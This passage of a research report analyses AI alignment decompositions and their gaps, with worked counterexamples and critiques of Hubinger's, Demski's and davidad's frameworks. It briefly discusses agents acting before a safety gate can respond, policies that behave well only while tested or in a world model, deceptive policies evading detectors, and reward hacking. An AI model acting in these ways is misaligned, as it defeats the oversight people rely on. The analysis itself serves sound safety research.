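Another option is to weaken the goal. "A mobilised ambulance reaches the scene" becomes "a mobilised ambulance reaches the scene unless it breaks down". Breakdowns no longer violate this goal, but people still need an ambulance. The engineers have to follow the change through the tree, either making sure another subgoal covers breakdowns or weakening the parent goal too. If they change only the leaf, the refinement above it may no longer be complete.

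The most useful form of mitigation achieves the parent goal even when the subgoal fails. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give the example of a mine with a pump. The parent goal is that no miner drowns, and one way to achieve it is to keep the mine from flooding. If water flows in faster than the pump can remove it, that subgoal fails, but an alarm that gets the miners out in time still achieves the parent goal. An equivalent for AI would be containment that prevents catastrophe even if training has instilled the wrong objective. The alarm works only if it sounds and the miners leave, and containment also depends on leaf goals that can fail.

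Every resolution calls for another round of analysis, because a new goal has its own obstacles and can conflict with goals already in the tree. Engineers stop when they consider the remaining obstacles acceptable, which may be well before they have a domain-complete list.

### Obstacles in systems that learn

Regression needs domain properties to reason from, but for a trained component the crucial ones are usually missing. For example, nobody can write down the conditions under which an image recognition model will detect a pedestrian. Bennaceur and colleagues therefore work in the opposite direction with their framework, REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail), in which engineers first make the system fail in tests and then group the failures into obstacles.

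The simulated car detects pedestrians with an image recognition model called YOLOv5, and an ordinary program controls its brakes. A grammar defines the possible scenarios, each made up of actors, an environment and their behaviour. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios from the grammar and favours those in which the car violates a requirement by hitting someone, braking late or braking for no reason. A failure counts only if the scenario is realistic and within the conditions the car is intended for.

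The experiments varied one or two factors at a time:

- With weather and clothing contrast fixed, the car consistently failed to detect children confidently enough to brake. Its detection of adults was comparatively stable.
- With pedestrians crossing from either side at long and short distances, it also failed to detect an adult at short distance, possibly because of a cluttered background.
- With brighter or darker clothing, it usually detected adults, but in at least one case bright clothing led to late braking.
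- In a simulator setting of 50% fog, it missed the children consistently and sometimes detected adults late.

Bennaceur and colleagues sort these failures into three obstacles: small pedestrians, poor contrast with the background, and fog. The formal definition requires an obstacle to guarantee that the goal fails. Fog and bright clothing don't guarantee failure, since the car still detected many adults in these conditions. They are better described as risk factors, and we may often be unable to find anything more definite for a trained component.

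Bennaceur and colleagues then tried several ways to fix the system.

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A larger version of the model | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
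| Brief retraining on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

They also revised the requirements, stating how far the car must be able to see and what it guarantees when it is unsure.

Cautious braking is a mitigation in van Lamsweerde and Letier's sense because it protects pedestrians without improving the detector. But a change that helps meet one goal can harm another. An earlier change to the model and its confidence thresholds reduced missed detections but made the car brake more often when it didn't need to.

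Some of these results need caution. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger model's late braking to its slower processing, which takes 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers only about two centimetres in the extra time, so this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The original fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the retest was no larger, a car that still failed 30% of the time would have had about a one in six chance of passing all five.

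The study did not compare REAL with any other process, and no real stakeholders took part. The methods in the table are also standard, so engineers might have tried them anyway. Bennaceur and colleagues say their results do not isolate the effect of REAL, whose role is to link each failure to the assumption or requirement behind it.

They also "do not claim completeness with respect to all possible failures in the real world". The search covers only what the grammar can express. The reported experiments did not include a dog running into the road, a pedestrian falling over, or an interaction between a pedestrian and a cyclist. Engineers can add these to the grammar, but someone has to think of them first. The cycle of finding and fixing failures is also not guaranteed to end, because each fix can cause new ones.

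The filter for realistic scenarios can also hide a gap. Bennaceur and colleagues count 50% fog as a valid test but treat extreme fog as outside the car's intended conditions. This is reasonable if something keeps the car off the road in extreme fog. Otherwise, the failure can still happen, even though the filter has removed it from the list.

With AI agents, the safeguard may also come too late. Another mitigation is the gate from Almohammadi and colleagues, which calls in a human. Its risk score rises as the agent keeps prompting a user who resists, and rises faster as the user's trust falls. In 100 simulated runs, the gate prevented every silent failure, while 96% of runs failed with a gate that relied on sensors alone. But the simulated user had a 70% chance of resisting at every step, so the score had many warning signs to draw on.

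The gate did much less on the recorded runs, which came from AgentHarm, a set of 208 scenarios that test whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. It raised the refusal rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 84.1% to 90.9% and that of GPT-OSS-120B from 95.5% to 100%. The other five models had refused less than 7% of the tasks without the gate, and their rates changed by 0.6 percentage points or less. Almohammadi and colleagues explain that these models carry out the harmful task before the score reaches the threshold. If so, an agent that acts before the warning signs have built up is an obstacle to the gate itself.

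The evidence for this explanation is weak. The test gave the five models the scenarios as plain chat messages and used a keyword search to detect refusals. A reply that the model lacked the necessary tools counted as compliance. Some of the five may therefore be safer than their scores indicate, and the test did not show any of them completing a harmful task before the gate could respond.

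## Do outer alignment, inner alignment and capability robustness together give aligned behaviour?

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed that outer alignment, inner alignment and capability robustness together give aligned behaviour. The post's implication diagram has impact alignment at the top. If all the arrows in the diagram are valid, a system with these three properties is impact aligned, meaning it never takes an action that people would judge catastrophic.

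### Two sources for one diagram

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described outer alignment as closing the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the base objective, and inner alignment as closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. It follows that if both gaps are exactly zero, the mesa-objective is what the programmers intend, but closing them completely is hard. The 2019 paper describes mesa-optimisers that are only approximately aligned, because a neural network may be unable to represent the base objective exactly.

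Even a perfect objective doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a system can pursue it badly. Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment covers only a system's motives, so it excludes this problem. He called this narrower property "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021).

In Hubinger's diagram, outer and inner alignment together give intent alignment, and adding capability robustness gives impact alignment. He explicitly rejects the popular view that impact alignment splits into just outer and inner alignment, because those two give only intent alignment.

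### The 2020 definitions

In the table below, π is the policy the system follows, r is its base objective, b is its behavioural objective, and m is its mesa-objective if it has one. The optimal policy for r, written opt(r), is what the system would do if it pursued r without making mistakes. The shorthand in the last column simplifies Hubinger's wording and is not his.

| Term | Condition | Shorthand |
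| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no actions that people would judge "bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic" | π is good |
| Intent alignment | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned with humans | opt(b) is good |
| Outer alignment | All models that perform optimally on the base objective, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", are intent aligned | opt(r) is good |
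| Objective robustness | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned with its base objective | opt(b) is acceptable by r |
| Inner alignment | The agent is a mesa-optimiser, and the optimal policy for its mesa-objective is impact aligned with its base objective | opt(m) is acceptable by r |
| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioural objective, even in deployment or off-distribution | π does well by b |

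Hubinger uses "perfect training and infinite data" to mean that the model gets the best possible score on every data point it ever encounters. A reward written for a training environment may be undefined in other parts of the world, and he has conceded that the concept of outer alignment starts to break down there.

The post doesn't explain what it means for a policy to be impact aligned with an *objective*. An objective assigns scores rather than judging actions, so a natural reading is that the policy never gets an unacceptably bad score.

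The diagram makes three claims:

1. Inner alignment gives objective robustness.
2. Outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment.
3. Intent alignment and capability robustness together give impact alignment.

Hubinger argues for each in about a sentence. The checks below are original, except for the objections credited to others. They use his definitions as written, though he may have intended stricter ones.

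### From inner alignment to objective robustness

Hubinger argues for the first implication by saying that a mesa-optimiser's behavioural objective "should match its mesa-objective". So if the mesa-objective is aligned with the base objective, the behavioural objective should be too.

Suppose a fire service has an agent like the one in the mazes. Its job is to lead people to doors, and every door in its training was red. This time training has instilled the right mesa-objective, so the agent searches for routes to doors, but it falsely believes that anything red is a door. In a burning building with blue doors, it leads people to a red cupboard, and nobody tells it that the cupboard isn't a door. It would turn round if someone did, which shows that it is looking for doors rather than red things.

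Inner alignment holds, since the optimal policy for reaching doors is exactly what the base objective rewards. Outer alignment holds too, assuming that the fire service wants the agent to reach a door. But the agent behaves as if it were pursuing red things, and the optimal policy for reaching red things scores very badly on the base objective, so the agent lacks objective robustness. It still has capability robustness, because it is very good at reaching red things. All three properties in the diagram's overall claim therefore hold, but the agent's behaviour is not aligned, since the people in the building don't get out.

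This verdict depends on how one works out the behavioural objective. Hubinger and colleagues' glossary formally defines it as the objective that "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an objective that would explain an agent's behaviour. It isn't clear what would make this inference perfect. Perfect inference might mean treating whatever the agent does as what it is after, in which case the fire-service agent is pursuing red things. Or it might mean allowing for mistakes, such as the agent's false belief about red things, in which case the recovered objective is "doors". On this second reading, the first implication holds for this agent, and the property it lacks is capability robustness.

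In an example from the 2019 paper, a false belief has the opposite effect. A cleaning robot has the mesa-objective of minimising the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, and it would stop if it learned the truth. Inner alignment fails here, so the robot isn't a counterexample to the first implication, but its behaviour is also a poor guide to its mesa-objective.

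When Hubinger and colleagues put the relation between the two objectives into mathematics, they adopt an assumption that rules out both cases:

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ denotes the trained model's parameters, π_θ its policy and O_mesa its mesa-objective. The model follows whichever policy has the highest expected score on its mesa-objective. It is reasonable to expect such a model's behavioural objective to match its mesa-objective, and the first implication then holds. Real agents may not behave this way. In the comments on a later post by Abram Demski, *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021), one reader pointed out that a person may want happiness above all and still often do things that don't maximise it.

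The implication also assumes that the system has a mesa-objective. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah doubted that actual systems have mesa-objectives, at least in the usual sense of the term. If a system has none, developers have to achieve objective robustness another way. Hubinger's diagram allows for this, because the second implication requires only objective robustness, however it is achieved.

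### From objective robustness to intent alignment

Hubinger argues that the second implication holds because outer alignment makes the base objective measure what people care about, and objective robustness aligns the behavioural objective with the base objective. So the behavioural objective must be aligned with people.

This would work if "aligned with" meant "equal to", as it more or less did in 2019. The 2020 definitions are looser. Objective robustness requires only a policy that is *acceptable* under the base objective, but outer alignment concerns only policies that are *optimal* for it.

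Consider a robot pharmacist. Its base objective is the share of prescriptions that it fills with the correct dose, and any score above 0.90 counts as acceptable. All the patients in its training were adults. In use, three patients in every hundred are children, for whom the adult dose is lethal. Suppose there are only three policies it could follow:

| Policy | What the robot does with 100 prescriptions | Score on the base objective | Result |
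| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Fits every dose to the patient | 1.00 | Good |
| B | Gives everyone the usual adult dose | 0.97 | Catastrophic |
| C | Fills 20 correctly and leaves 80 to a human pharmacist | 0.20 | Useless |

The base objective is outer aligned, because A is its only optimal policy and A is good. Suppose the robot has learned to aim for the usual adult dose, so that B is the optimal policy for its behavioural objective. B scores 0.97, which is acceptable, so the robot has objective robustness. Both premises hold, but B kills three children, so the robot isn't intent aligned and the second implication fails.

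Capability robustness doesn't help, because a robot that is very good at giving everyone the adult dose is capability-robust and will kill the children more reliably than a less capable one would. Training scores don't distinguish A from B either, since both score 1.00 when every patient is an adult.

The base objective satisfies the definition of outer alignment, which concerns only the policy with the top score. It is arguably still a bad objective, because it treats a lethal dose as no worse than a prescription left for someone else to fill. If each lethal dose scored −10 instead of 0, B's score would fall to (97 − 30)/100 = 0.67, which is no longer acceptable, and the counterexample would disappear. Whoever writes the base objective therefore has to do more than satisfy the definition.

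Another response is to read objective robustness strictly, so that only an optimal score is acceptable. This makes the second implication valid, because the optimal policy for the behavioural objective must then be A. It also makes objective robustness extremely hard to achieve. A robot whose learned objective led it to prescribe the wrong dose once in a million prescriptions would not be objective robust, even if the error were harmless.

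Demski raised a related doubt when he redrew the diagram in 2021. He suspected that having the very best policy be aligned was necessary but not sufficient, because other policies could perform extremely well and still be severely misaligned, and nobody expects training to find the very best one. His doubt is about what training will produce, while the pharmacist example shows that the implication fails logically. Both concern policies just below the best, which the definition of outer alignment doesn't cover.

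### From good intentions to good results

Under the third implication, intent alignment and capability robustness are together supposed to give impact alignment. Intent alignment ensures that the behavioural objective is good, and capability robustness ensures that the system pursues it effectively even off-distribution. Hubinger concludes that the model will "always take aligned actions".

Vanessa Kosoy questioned this step in a review of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. Kosoy's example is an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds an unaligned transformative AI. The researcher's behaviour demonstrates an aligned objective, so this looks like intent alignment. Kosoy asks in what sense the researcher lacks capability robustness, and answers "I don't know."

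Someone can perform well without being right every time. Suppose the researcher makes 10,000 decisions over a career, and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. Someone who avoids catastrophe in 99.99% of decisions is performing well by most standards, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over the career is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Hubinger's conclusion contains the word "always", but nothing in the definition of capability robustness is that strong.

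It is also unclear how well any system can perform off-distribution. Kosoy points to the no-free-lunch theorems, which roughly imply that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. Any guarantee of good performance therefore has to exclude some situations, and the 2020 definition doesn't specify which. Kosoy guesses that the agent is meant to keep learning as it goes, or to notice when a situation is unfamiliar and fail gracefully.

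If we took behaviour at face value, building the unaligned AI would count as part of what the researcher was pursuing. The researcher would then never have been intent aligned, and so would no longer be a counterexample. But on this reading every agent pursues its behavioural objective perfectly, because the objective is whatever makes its behaviour optimal. Every agent is therefore capability robust, and intent alignment is the same as impact alignment. Demski objects to this in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, asking why we should distinguish the two at all if the behavioural objective depends on what the system actually accomplishes.

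The face-value reading also brings back the fire-service agent. So the first and third implications can't both hold on the same reading of "perfect inverse reinforcement learning", because the first needs a reading that allows for mistakes and the third needs one that doesn't.

A more direct repair is to redefine capability robustness so that it rules out catastrophic mistakes. Kosoy's researcher then lacks capability robustness. The third implication becomes valid because intent alignment rules out catastrophes that a system causes on purpose, and capability robustness rules out accidental ones.

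But capability robustness now nearly restates impact alignment. The team responsible for it has to prevent every accidental catastrophe, including the researcher's. To prevent that one, the team has to make sure that a well-meaning agent never builds an unaligned AI, which is a large part of the problem the diagram was supposed to break up. A less circular repair would limit how far a system may fall short of its objective in any one situation, but it would work only if small shortfalls were harmless.

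### Three meanings of intent alignment

So far "intent alignment" has had Hubinger's meaning. Christiano and Demski use the term differently, and an implication that holds under one meaning may not hold under another.

Suppose an assistant drains a marsh because it wrongly believes its user wants that, when the user wants to protect the marsh. Christiano would call it aligned, like the assistant that buys the wrong fruit. On Hubinger's definition, the answer again depends on inverse reinforcement learning. If we take the assistant's behaviour at face value, its objective is to drain the marsh, and it isn't intent aligned. If we correct for the false belief, its objective is to do what the user wants, and it is intent aligned.

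Conversely, an agent may satisfy Hubinger's definition but not Christiano's. Suppose it simply wants to deliver oranges and would continue even if its user stopped liking them. As long as the user likes oranges, the agent may satisfy Hubinger's definition, but it doesn't satisfy Christiano's because it isn't trying to do what the user wants. An objective that happens to be good therefore doesn't entail the right motive, and the second implication fails for Christiano's meaning even if we fix the problem with the pharmacist.

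The third implication fails too, and Christiano never claimed otherwise. His list of mistakes that an aligned assistant might make includes building an unaligned AI, which is Kosoy's example. He also counts moral and psychological errors as compatible with alignment. His version would lead to impact alignment only if the system were also competent in a very broad sense that includes knowing what people want. Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise and warns against assuming that a system's motives match the objective that training optimised, since evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but that doesn't mean humans are trying to maximise it.

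Demski proposed defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective instead of the behavioural objective, so that a system is intent aligned if opt(m) is good. He thinks this is truer to the idea of intent. Outer and inner alignment then lead directly to intent alignment, without objective robustness in between. He also says he dreads explaining Hubinger's version to beginners. The fire-service agent counts as intent aligned under this definition, which seems right because it was always looking for doors.

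Capability robustness is then the wrong condition to add, because the agent may be good at pursuing something other than its mesa-objective. Demski replaces it with "inner robustness", which means performing well on the mesa-objective even off-distribution. The fire-service agent lacks inner robustness, so it is no longer a counterexample. The pharmacist still is one if its mesa-objective is "give the usual adult dose". Kosoy's researcher, who performs well by any ordinary standard, also remains a counterexample.

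The change also affects outer alignment, because Hubinger's definition of it refers to intent alignment and Demski doesn't give a new one. With the new meaning of intent alignment, a base objective is outer aligned only if every model that performs optimally on it has a good mesa-objective. A harmless objective like "clean the room" would fail this test, because the cleaning robot with the false belief could clean perfectly for as long as anyone used it, despite its terrible mesa-objective. The simplest fix is to define outer alignment without mentioning intent, as the requirement that opt(r) is good.

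One reader objected that Demski's version is too narrow, because if acting intentionally requires a mesa-objective in the strict sense, even humans may not act intentionally. Shah was happy to use "mesa-objective" for whatever the system is trying to do, but this returns to Christiano's imprecise meaning.

| Whose meaning | Does the step up to intent alignment hold? | Does the step from intent to impact alignment hold? |
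| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano: the system is trying to do what its user wants | No, unless a good objective also implies the right motive | No, unless the system's competence rules out catastrophic mistakes, including mistakes about what people want |
| Hubinger: opt(b) is good | Only if every policy acceptable by r is good | Only if doing well by b rules out catastrophic mistakes |
| Demski: opt(m) is good | Only if every policy acceptable by r is good, and outer alignment has a separate definition | Only if doing well by m rules out catastrophic mistakes |

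The first implication isn't in the table because it doesn't involve intent alignment. Its conditions are the same for Christiano and Hubinger, and Demski's version doesn't use it.

Disagreements like this aren't limited to one diagram. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three concepts of AI alignment in the machine learning literature and argues that a realistic intervention may promote alignment in one sense but undermine it in another. Someone who establishes a subgoal as one author defines it can't assume that it will support an implication that relies on another author's definition.

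### What would make the tree complete?

With Hubinger's definitions, the three properties do entail impact alignment if four further conditions hold:

- The system is a mesa-optimiser.
- In every situation that the system meets, opt(b) and opt(m) do the same thing.
- Every policy that is acceptable by r is good.
- If opt(b) is good, every policy that does well by b is good.

Inner alignment means that opt(m) is acceptable by r. By the second condition, opt(b) is also acceptable by r, which is objective robustness. By the third condition, opt(b) is good, so the system is intent aligned. Capability robustness means that π does well by b, so by the fourth condition, π is good.

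Each counterexample violates one of these conditions. The fire-service agent, if the example is taken at face value, behaves as if it had an objective other than its mesa-objective. The pharmacist's base objective gives a catastrophic policy an acceptable score. Kosoy's researcher performs well but still causes a catastrophe.

The derivation requires every policy acceptable by r to be good, rather than using outer alignment as Hubinger defined it. This requirement is stronger, since the optimal policy for r is presumably acceptable by r. The people who write the base objective therefore need to aim for the stronger requirement. If developers can establish objective robustness directly, they don't need inner alignment or the first two conditions.

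None of the four conditions is a domain property, so somebody has to bring each of them about, and it isn't always obvious who should. A team working only on capability robustness or only on objectives can't establish the last condition, because how far a system falls short of its behavioural objective depends on its competence, and how much harm a given shortfall does depends on the objective.

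## Do the revised decompositions close the gaps?

The parts of Hubinger's 2020 diagram are sufficient for impact alignment only if four extra conditions hold. Three other decompositions break down the same top-level goal differently. Demski's starts from good behaviour in training rather than from the system's objectives. The second scores whole policies and looks for a high-scoring one. In the third, also by Hubinger, developers describe the model they want and explain why training will produce it.

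One complete refinement would be enough to close the gaps, so we can test each refinement separately. The fire-service agent, the robot pharmacist and Kosoy's well-meaning researcher were all problem cases for the original diagram, so they make good test cases. The checks and derivations here are this report's own unless credited to someone else.

### Demski's second route

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* ends with a second decomposition, in which outer alignment and *robustness* together give impact alignment. A robust system performs well on its base objective even off-distribution, which requires both objective robustness and capability robustness. When Demski first merged the two decompositions into an and-or graph, both routes to impact alignment needed outer alignment, objective robustness and capability robustness, and differed only in which two they combined first.

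But researchers on the two routes used these terms differently. In June 2021, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco contrasted Hubinger's *objective-focused* approach with a *generalisation-focused* one, which they took from Rohin Shah's talks and comments. Shah asks how to get "strong performance in normal situations" and "acceptable behavior in all situations". On this approach, outer alignment means only that the base objective produces the right behaviour on the training distribution, which developers can check. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Demski suggested calling this "on-distribution alignment".

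Demski's revised graph, from July 2021, gives each route its own terms:

- Objective-focused: outer alignment and inner alignment give intent alignment. Adding inner robustness gives impact alignment.
- Generalisation-focused: objective robustness and capability robustness give robustness. Adding on-distribution alignment gives impact alignment.

The objective-focused route still requires a mesa-objective. Demski thinks many researchers who favour it would be happy with a system that has no internal optimiser, but the graph has no place for such a system. He considered counting it as inner aligned, but decided this would let in "a lot of dumb things". It would also break the next step, because a system without a mesa-objective could be inner aligned without any intent.

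The generalisation-focused route drops this requirement, which also removes the problem of the fire-service agent. In a building with blue doors, the agent's behaviour scores badly on the base objective, so we can say the agent isn't robust without deciding whether it was really looking for doors.

The pharmacist example is still a problem, and a slight change makes it worse. Suppose the base objective is now the share of patients who get the usual adult dose. All the patients in training are adults, so this objective produces the right behaviour there. The robot learns to pursue exactly this objective, and in use it scores 1.00 on it. It is therefore aligned on-distribution and robust, even though it kills every child it serves.

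This counterexample is possible because Demski's graph weakens outer alignment without changing robustness to match. Robustness still means doing well by the base objective in new situations, but the base objective no longer has to be good in those situations.

### Can parts of one route stand in for parts of the other?

Demski connected the corresponding parts of the two routes with double-headed arrows, which he called pseudo-equivalences. Some hold in only one direction, or only under further conditions.

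| Objective-focused part | Generalisation-focused part | Does the first imply the second? | Does the second imply the first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outer alignment | On-distribution alignment | Yes, if training succeeds | No |
| Inner alignment | Objective robustness | If the system is capable enough for its behaviour to match its mesa-objective | If it has a mesa-objective and is sufficiently agent-like |
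| Inner robustness | Capability robustness | Yes | If it has a mesa-objective and that is what it pursues |

Demski pairs the first two because a base objective affects the system only through training, so its values outside training shouldn't matter, but the argument does depend on those values. The robot that gives everyone the adult dose can also be inner aligned and inner robust, since its goal is exactly what its base objective rewards and it is very good at achieving it. The objective-focused route therefore fails too if we replace outer alignment with on-distribution alignment.

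A reader asked Demski why the graph didn't also combine intent alignment with robustness. He answered that a model might have a mesa-objective that is good for people, but be very bad at achieving it and very good at achieving something else. Robustness means only that the system does well on its base objective, and the combination doesn't ensure that the base objective is good. Demski still thought anyone who could achieve both would be in a pretty good position.

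### Rewards for situations that never come up in training

Suppose the pharmacist's developers rewrite the base objective so that it scores children's doses correctly. If every patient in training is still an adult, the old and new versions give every dose in training the same score. With the same data and the same random choices, training will produce exactly the same robot as before the change.

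Demski noticed a puzzle in his own graph. Objective robustness depends on the base objective's values off-distribution, but in present-day machine learning only its values on the training data can influence the result. It is therefore unclear where the system would get the missing information.

He saw two possible answers. One is to rely on training to generalise correctly, by providing enough data and choosing methods with suitable *inductive biases*, meaning that they tend to find the right policy rather than others that fit the data equally well. The other is to supply the information through inner alignment, which brings back the mesa-objectives that this route was supposed to avoid.

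*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a version of the first answer. An adversary selects training levels on which an agent falls far short of the best possible score. If the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, these tend to be levels on which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. In a game called Cheese in the Corner, agents trained this way generalised correctly even when only 1% of the available levels distinguished the two goals. Agents trained on randomly sampled levels could fail at proportions where this method still worked.

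The method resolves the puzzle by adding the missing situations to training. But the adversary can choose only from levels that the developers' program can generate, so it can't select a level with a blue door, or a child with a prescription, if the program never produces one.

Shah also preferred the first answer, because he doesn't expect systems to have mesa-objectives in the relevant sense. He noted that a system only has to behave well in situations that actually happen, and that developers can retrain it regularly to limit how far those situations drift from its training. They can also train several models and act only when all of them agree, or give an overseer a veto. None of this provides a formal guarantee for every situation, which Shah considers "pretty doomed anyway". Agreement is also weak evidence if the models were all trained only on adults.

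### What does "acceptably" have to mean?

After this exchange, Demski redefined objective robustness so that the behavioural objective only has to generalise *acceptably* off-distribution, rather than match the base objective there. He did not define "acceptably", but wanted it to meet two conditions. We should be happy with a model that does well on average in training and acceptably everywhere else, and generalising acceptably should hopefully be easier than generalising exactly right.

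Both versions of the pharmacist now fail, since killing children is not acceptable on any sensible reading. But Demski's first condition is close to a statement that the refinement is complete, so any meaning of "acceptable" that satisfies it makes the route work by definition. Until someone finds such a meaning, the definition describes what a solution would have to achieve.

Koch and Langosco give a stricter reading, on which the model "never performs catastrophically on any input". If impact alignment means only the absence of catastrophes, this condition alone entails it. On-distribution alignment is then redundant, so the refinement isn't minimal. Developers would still want on-distribution alignment, because a robot that leaves every prescription to a human pharmacist behaves acceptably but is useless. Demski accepts that his revised route gives a weaker kind of alignment, in which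 the system doesn't do anything terrible.

Whether Kosoy's researcher is ruled out depends on what has to be acceptable. Demski's definition requires only an acceptable behavioural objective, so someone with a good objective can still cause a catastrophe by mistake. Koch and Langosco's reading requires acceptable behaviour, which rules the researcher out but also covers most of what capability robustness covers. They regard failures of objectives and capability as the ends of a spectrum, with no sharp boundary between them.

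### A statistical version of the second route

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's framework can formalise the generalisation-focused route. Each requirement has its own measure of loss, distribution of examples, and threshold for acceptable loss. Once a system meets a threshold, further improvement on that requirement doesn't count. If correct doses for children are a separate requirement, success with adults can't make up for failing it, however few of the patients are children.

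Their training method works in rounds. Each round trains a model on a weighted mixture of the requirements, then gives more weight to those on which the model did badly. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random each time someone uses it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, with high probability, this system meets every training requirement, given two assumptions:

- Some single model meets almost every requirement in the population with room to spare.
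- In every round, training comes close enough to the best possible result for that round's weights.

The second assumption is strong, as they acknowledge, because it concerns performance on the full distribution of examples, not only the training sample. The guarantee also covers only the average over the models, so the system can still pass if one model in twenty performs terribly on a requirement and the others do very well.

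This roughly corresponds to on-distribution alignment. For robustness, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer a test in which developers draw fresh requirements from the population, try the finished system on new examples of each, and accept it only if it passes them all. With 600 requirements and 35 examples of each, a system that misses more than 1% of the population's requirements by more than 0.1 (on a loss scale from 0 to 1) has at most a 5% chance of passing.

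That is useful evidence, but the remaining 1% could include every requirement whose violation is catastrophic. The test also comes after training. Most of the problem for this route is determining when success on the training requirements will extend to new ones, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call "the principal question left open".

### Scoring whole policies

A different line of work keeps the objective at the centre but drops the question of what the system is trying to do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) splits the problem into learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training a policy to optimise it. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad (2022), in *Reframing inner alignment*, gives a more exact version, which he credits to John Wentworth:

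- *Reward specification*: find a function J that scores whole policies, such that every optimal or nearly optimal policy for J is desirable.
- *Adequate policy learning*: find a policy that actually is optimal or nearly optimal for J.

"Nearly optimal" means scoring within some small number ε of the best possible score. If every such policy is safe, and training finds one with probability greater than p, then training produces a safe policy with probability greater than p. The refinement is complete as long as both parts use the same ε.

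The original pharmacist example shows why they must. Policy B, which gives everyone the adult dose, scores only 0.03 less than the best policy, A. If ε is 0.05, B counts as nearly optimal, so the developers haven't solved reward specification. If ε is 0.02, only A counts, so they have solved it, but training has to come within 0.02 of the best score. If one team specified rewards with ε = 0.02 and another trained with ε = 0.05, both could report success and the robot could still follow B.

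This split also removes the need to separate bad intentions from incompetence. davidad doubts that anyone can define incompetence in a way that excludes policies "that still kill you", and imagines an AI that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere because it forgot people need it. An adequate J gives such a policy a low score whatever the AI's motives, and does the same for the fire-service agent and Kosoy's researcher.

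The drawback is that J has to score a policy on everything it might do, including in rare situations that never come up in training, which requires a formal model of the world. Another researcher, Erik Jenner, objected that this moves most of what people call inner alignment into reward specification, including the problem of a policy that behaves well only while it is being tested. davidad replied that a bad policy must do something bad on some trajectory (a course of events from start to finish), so J only has to recognise bad outcomes. He counts computing J, which is likely to be extremely hard, as part of policy learning.

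Jenner objected that a policy could behave well in the world model but destroy the real world if the AI can detect a difference between the two. davidad agreed that this would be a weakness.

Jenner and davidad also disagreed about whether developers should look inside a trained model for signs of a wrong objective. Two models can behave identically in every situation while working differently inside. Davidad argues that if a detector flags only one of them, a search for policies that pass the detector may find the other. He would rather prove that the policy performs well on J. Jenner thinks an imperfect detector could still be enough, because it is meant to push training away from simple deceptive policies, and their disguised equivalents may be too complicated for training to find.

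*Misaligned by Design* (2025) gives similar-sounding definitions for classification tasks such as diagnosing pneumonia. A loss function achieves *internal alignment* if it produces a model that does as well as possible by that loss function. It achieves *external alignment* if the model it produces, combined with a rule for turning predictions into decisions, maximises the human's expected utility. External alignment already includes the result of training, so it is sufficient on its own if the top goal is to maximise the human's utility. The pair is therefore not a minimal refinement. Reward specification doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't imply that training finds a good policy.

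### How much does an imperfect score cost?

No J will match what people want exactly. Let U be a policy's true value to people, and suppose that J and U differ by at most e1 for every policy. Suppose also that training finds a policy whose J is within e2 of the highest possible. Call this policy "learned", and call the policy with the highest U "best". Then:

U(learned) ≥ J(learned) − e1

J(learned) ≥ J(best) − e2

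J(best) ≥ U(best) − e1

The first and third lines hold because J is never off by more than e1. The second holds because the learned policy is within e2 of the highest J, which is at least J(best). Putting them together gives

U(learned) ≥ U(best) − (2·e1 + e2)

The error e1 counts twice because J may be too high for the learned policy and too low for the best one. If e1 is 0.02 and e2 is 0.05, the loss in true value is at most 0.09. The loss is exactly 0.09 if, for example, the best policy has a U of 1.00 and a J of 0.98, the highest J of any policy, while the learned policy has a U of 0.91 and a J of 0.93.

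This secures impact alignment only if every policy within 0.09 of the best on U is safe. But if U is 1 when things go well and 0 in a catastrophe, a policy with a 9% chance of catastrophe scores only 0.09 below one with no chance of catastrophe. The developers would need a much smaller bound, or a U that gives catastrophes far more weight.

The bound also requires J to be accurate for *every* policy, or at least for the two in the derivation. Accuracy on the training data isn't enough. If the training data includes only adults, a J based on it makes no error on any training example and gives policy B a perfect score, so B is optimal for J. But B's true value could be arbitrarily bad.

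*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports an experiment in which a few errors in the reward were enough to produce poor policies. The experimenters generated three small artificial decision problems. In each, they added a bonus to the correct reward for three transitions (steps from a particular state by a particular action) and left the rest of the reward unchanged. The policies that were optimal for the altered rewards ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. The experimenters chose the transitions and the size of the bonus to get bad results, so the experiment doesn't show that such errors are usually this harmful.

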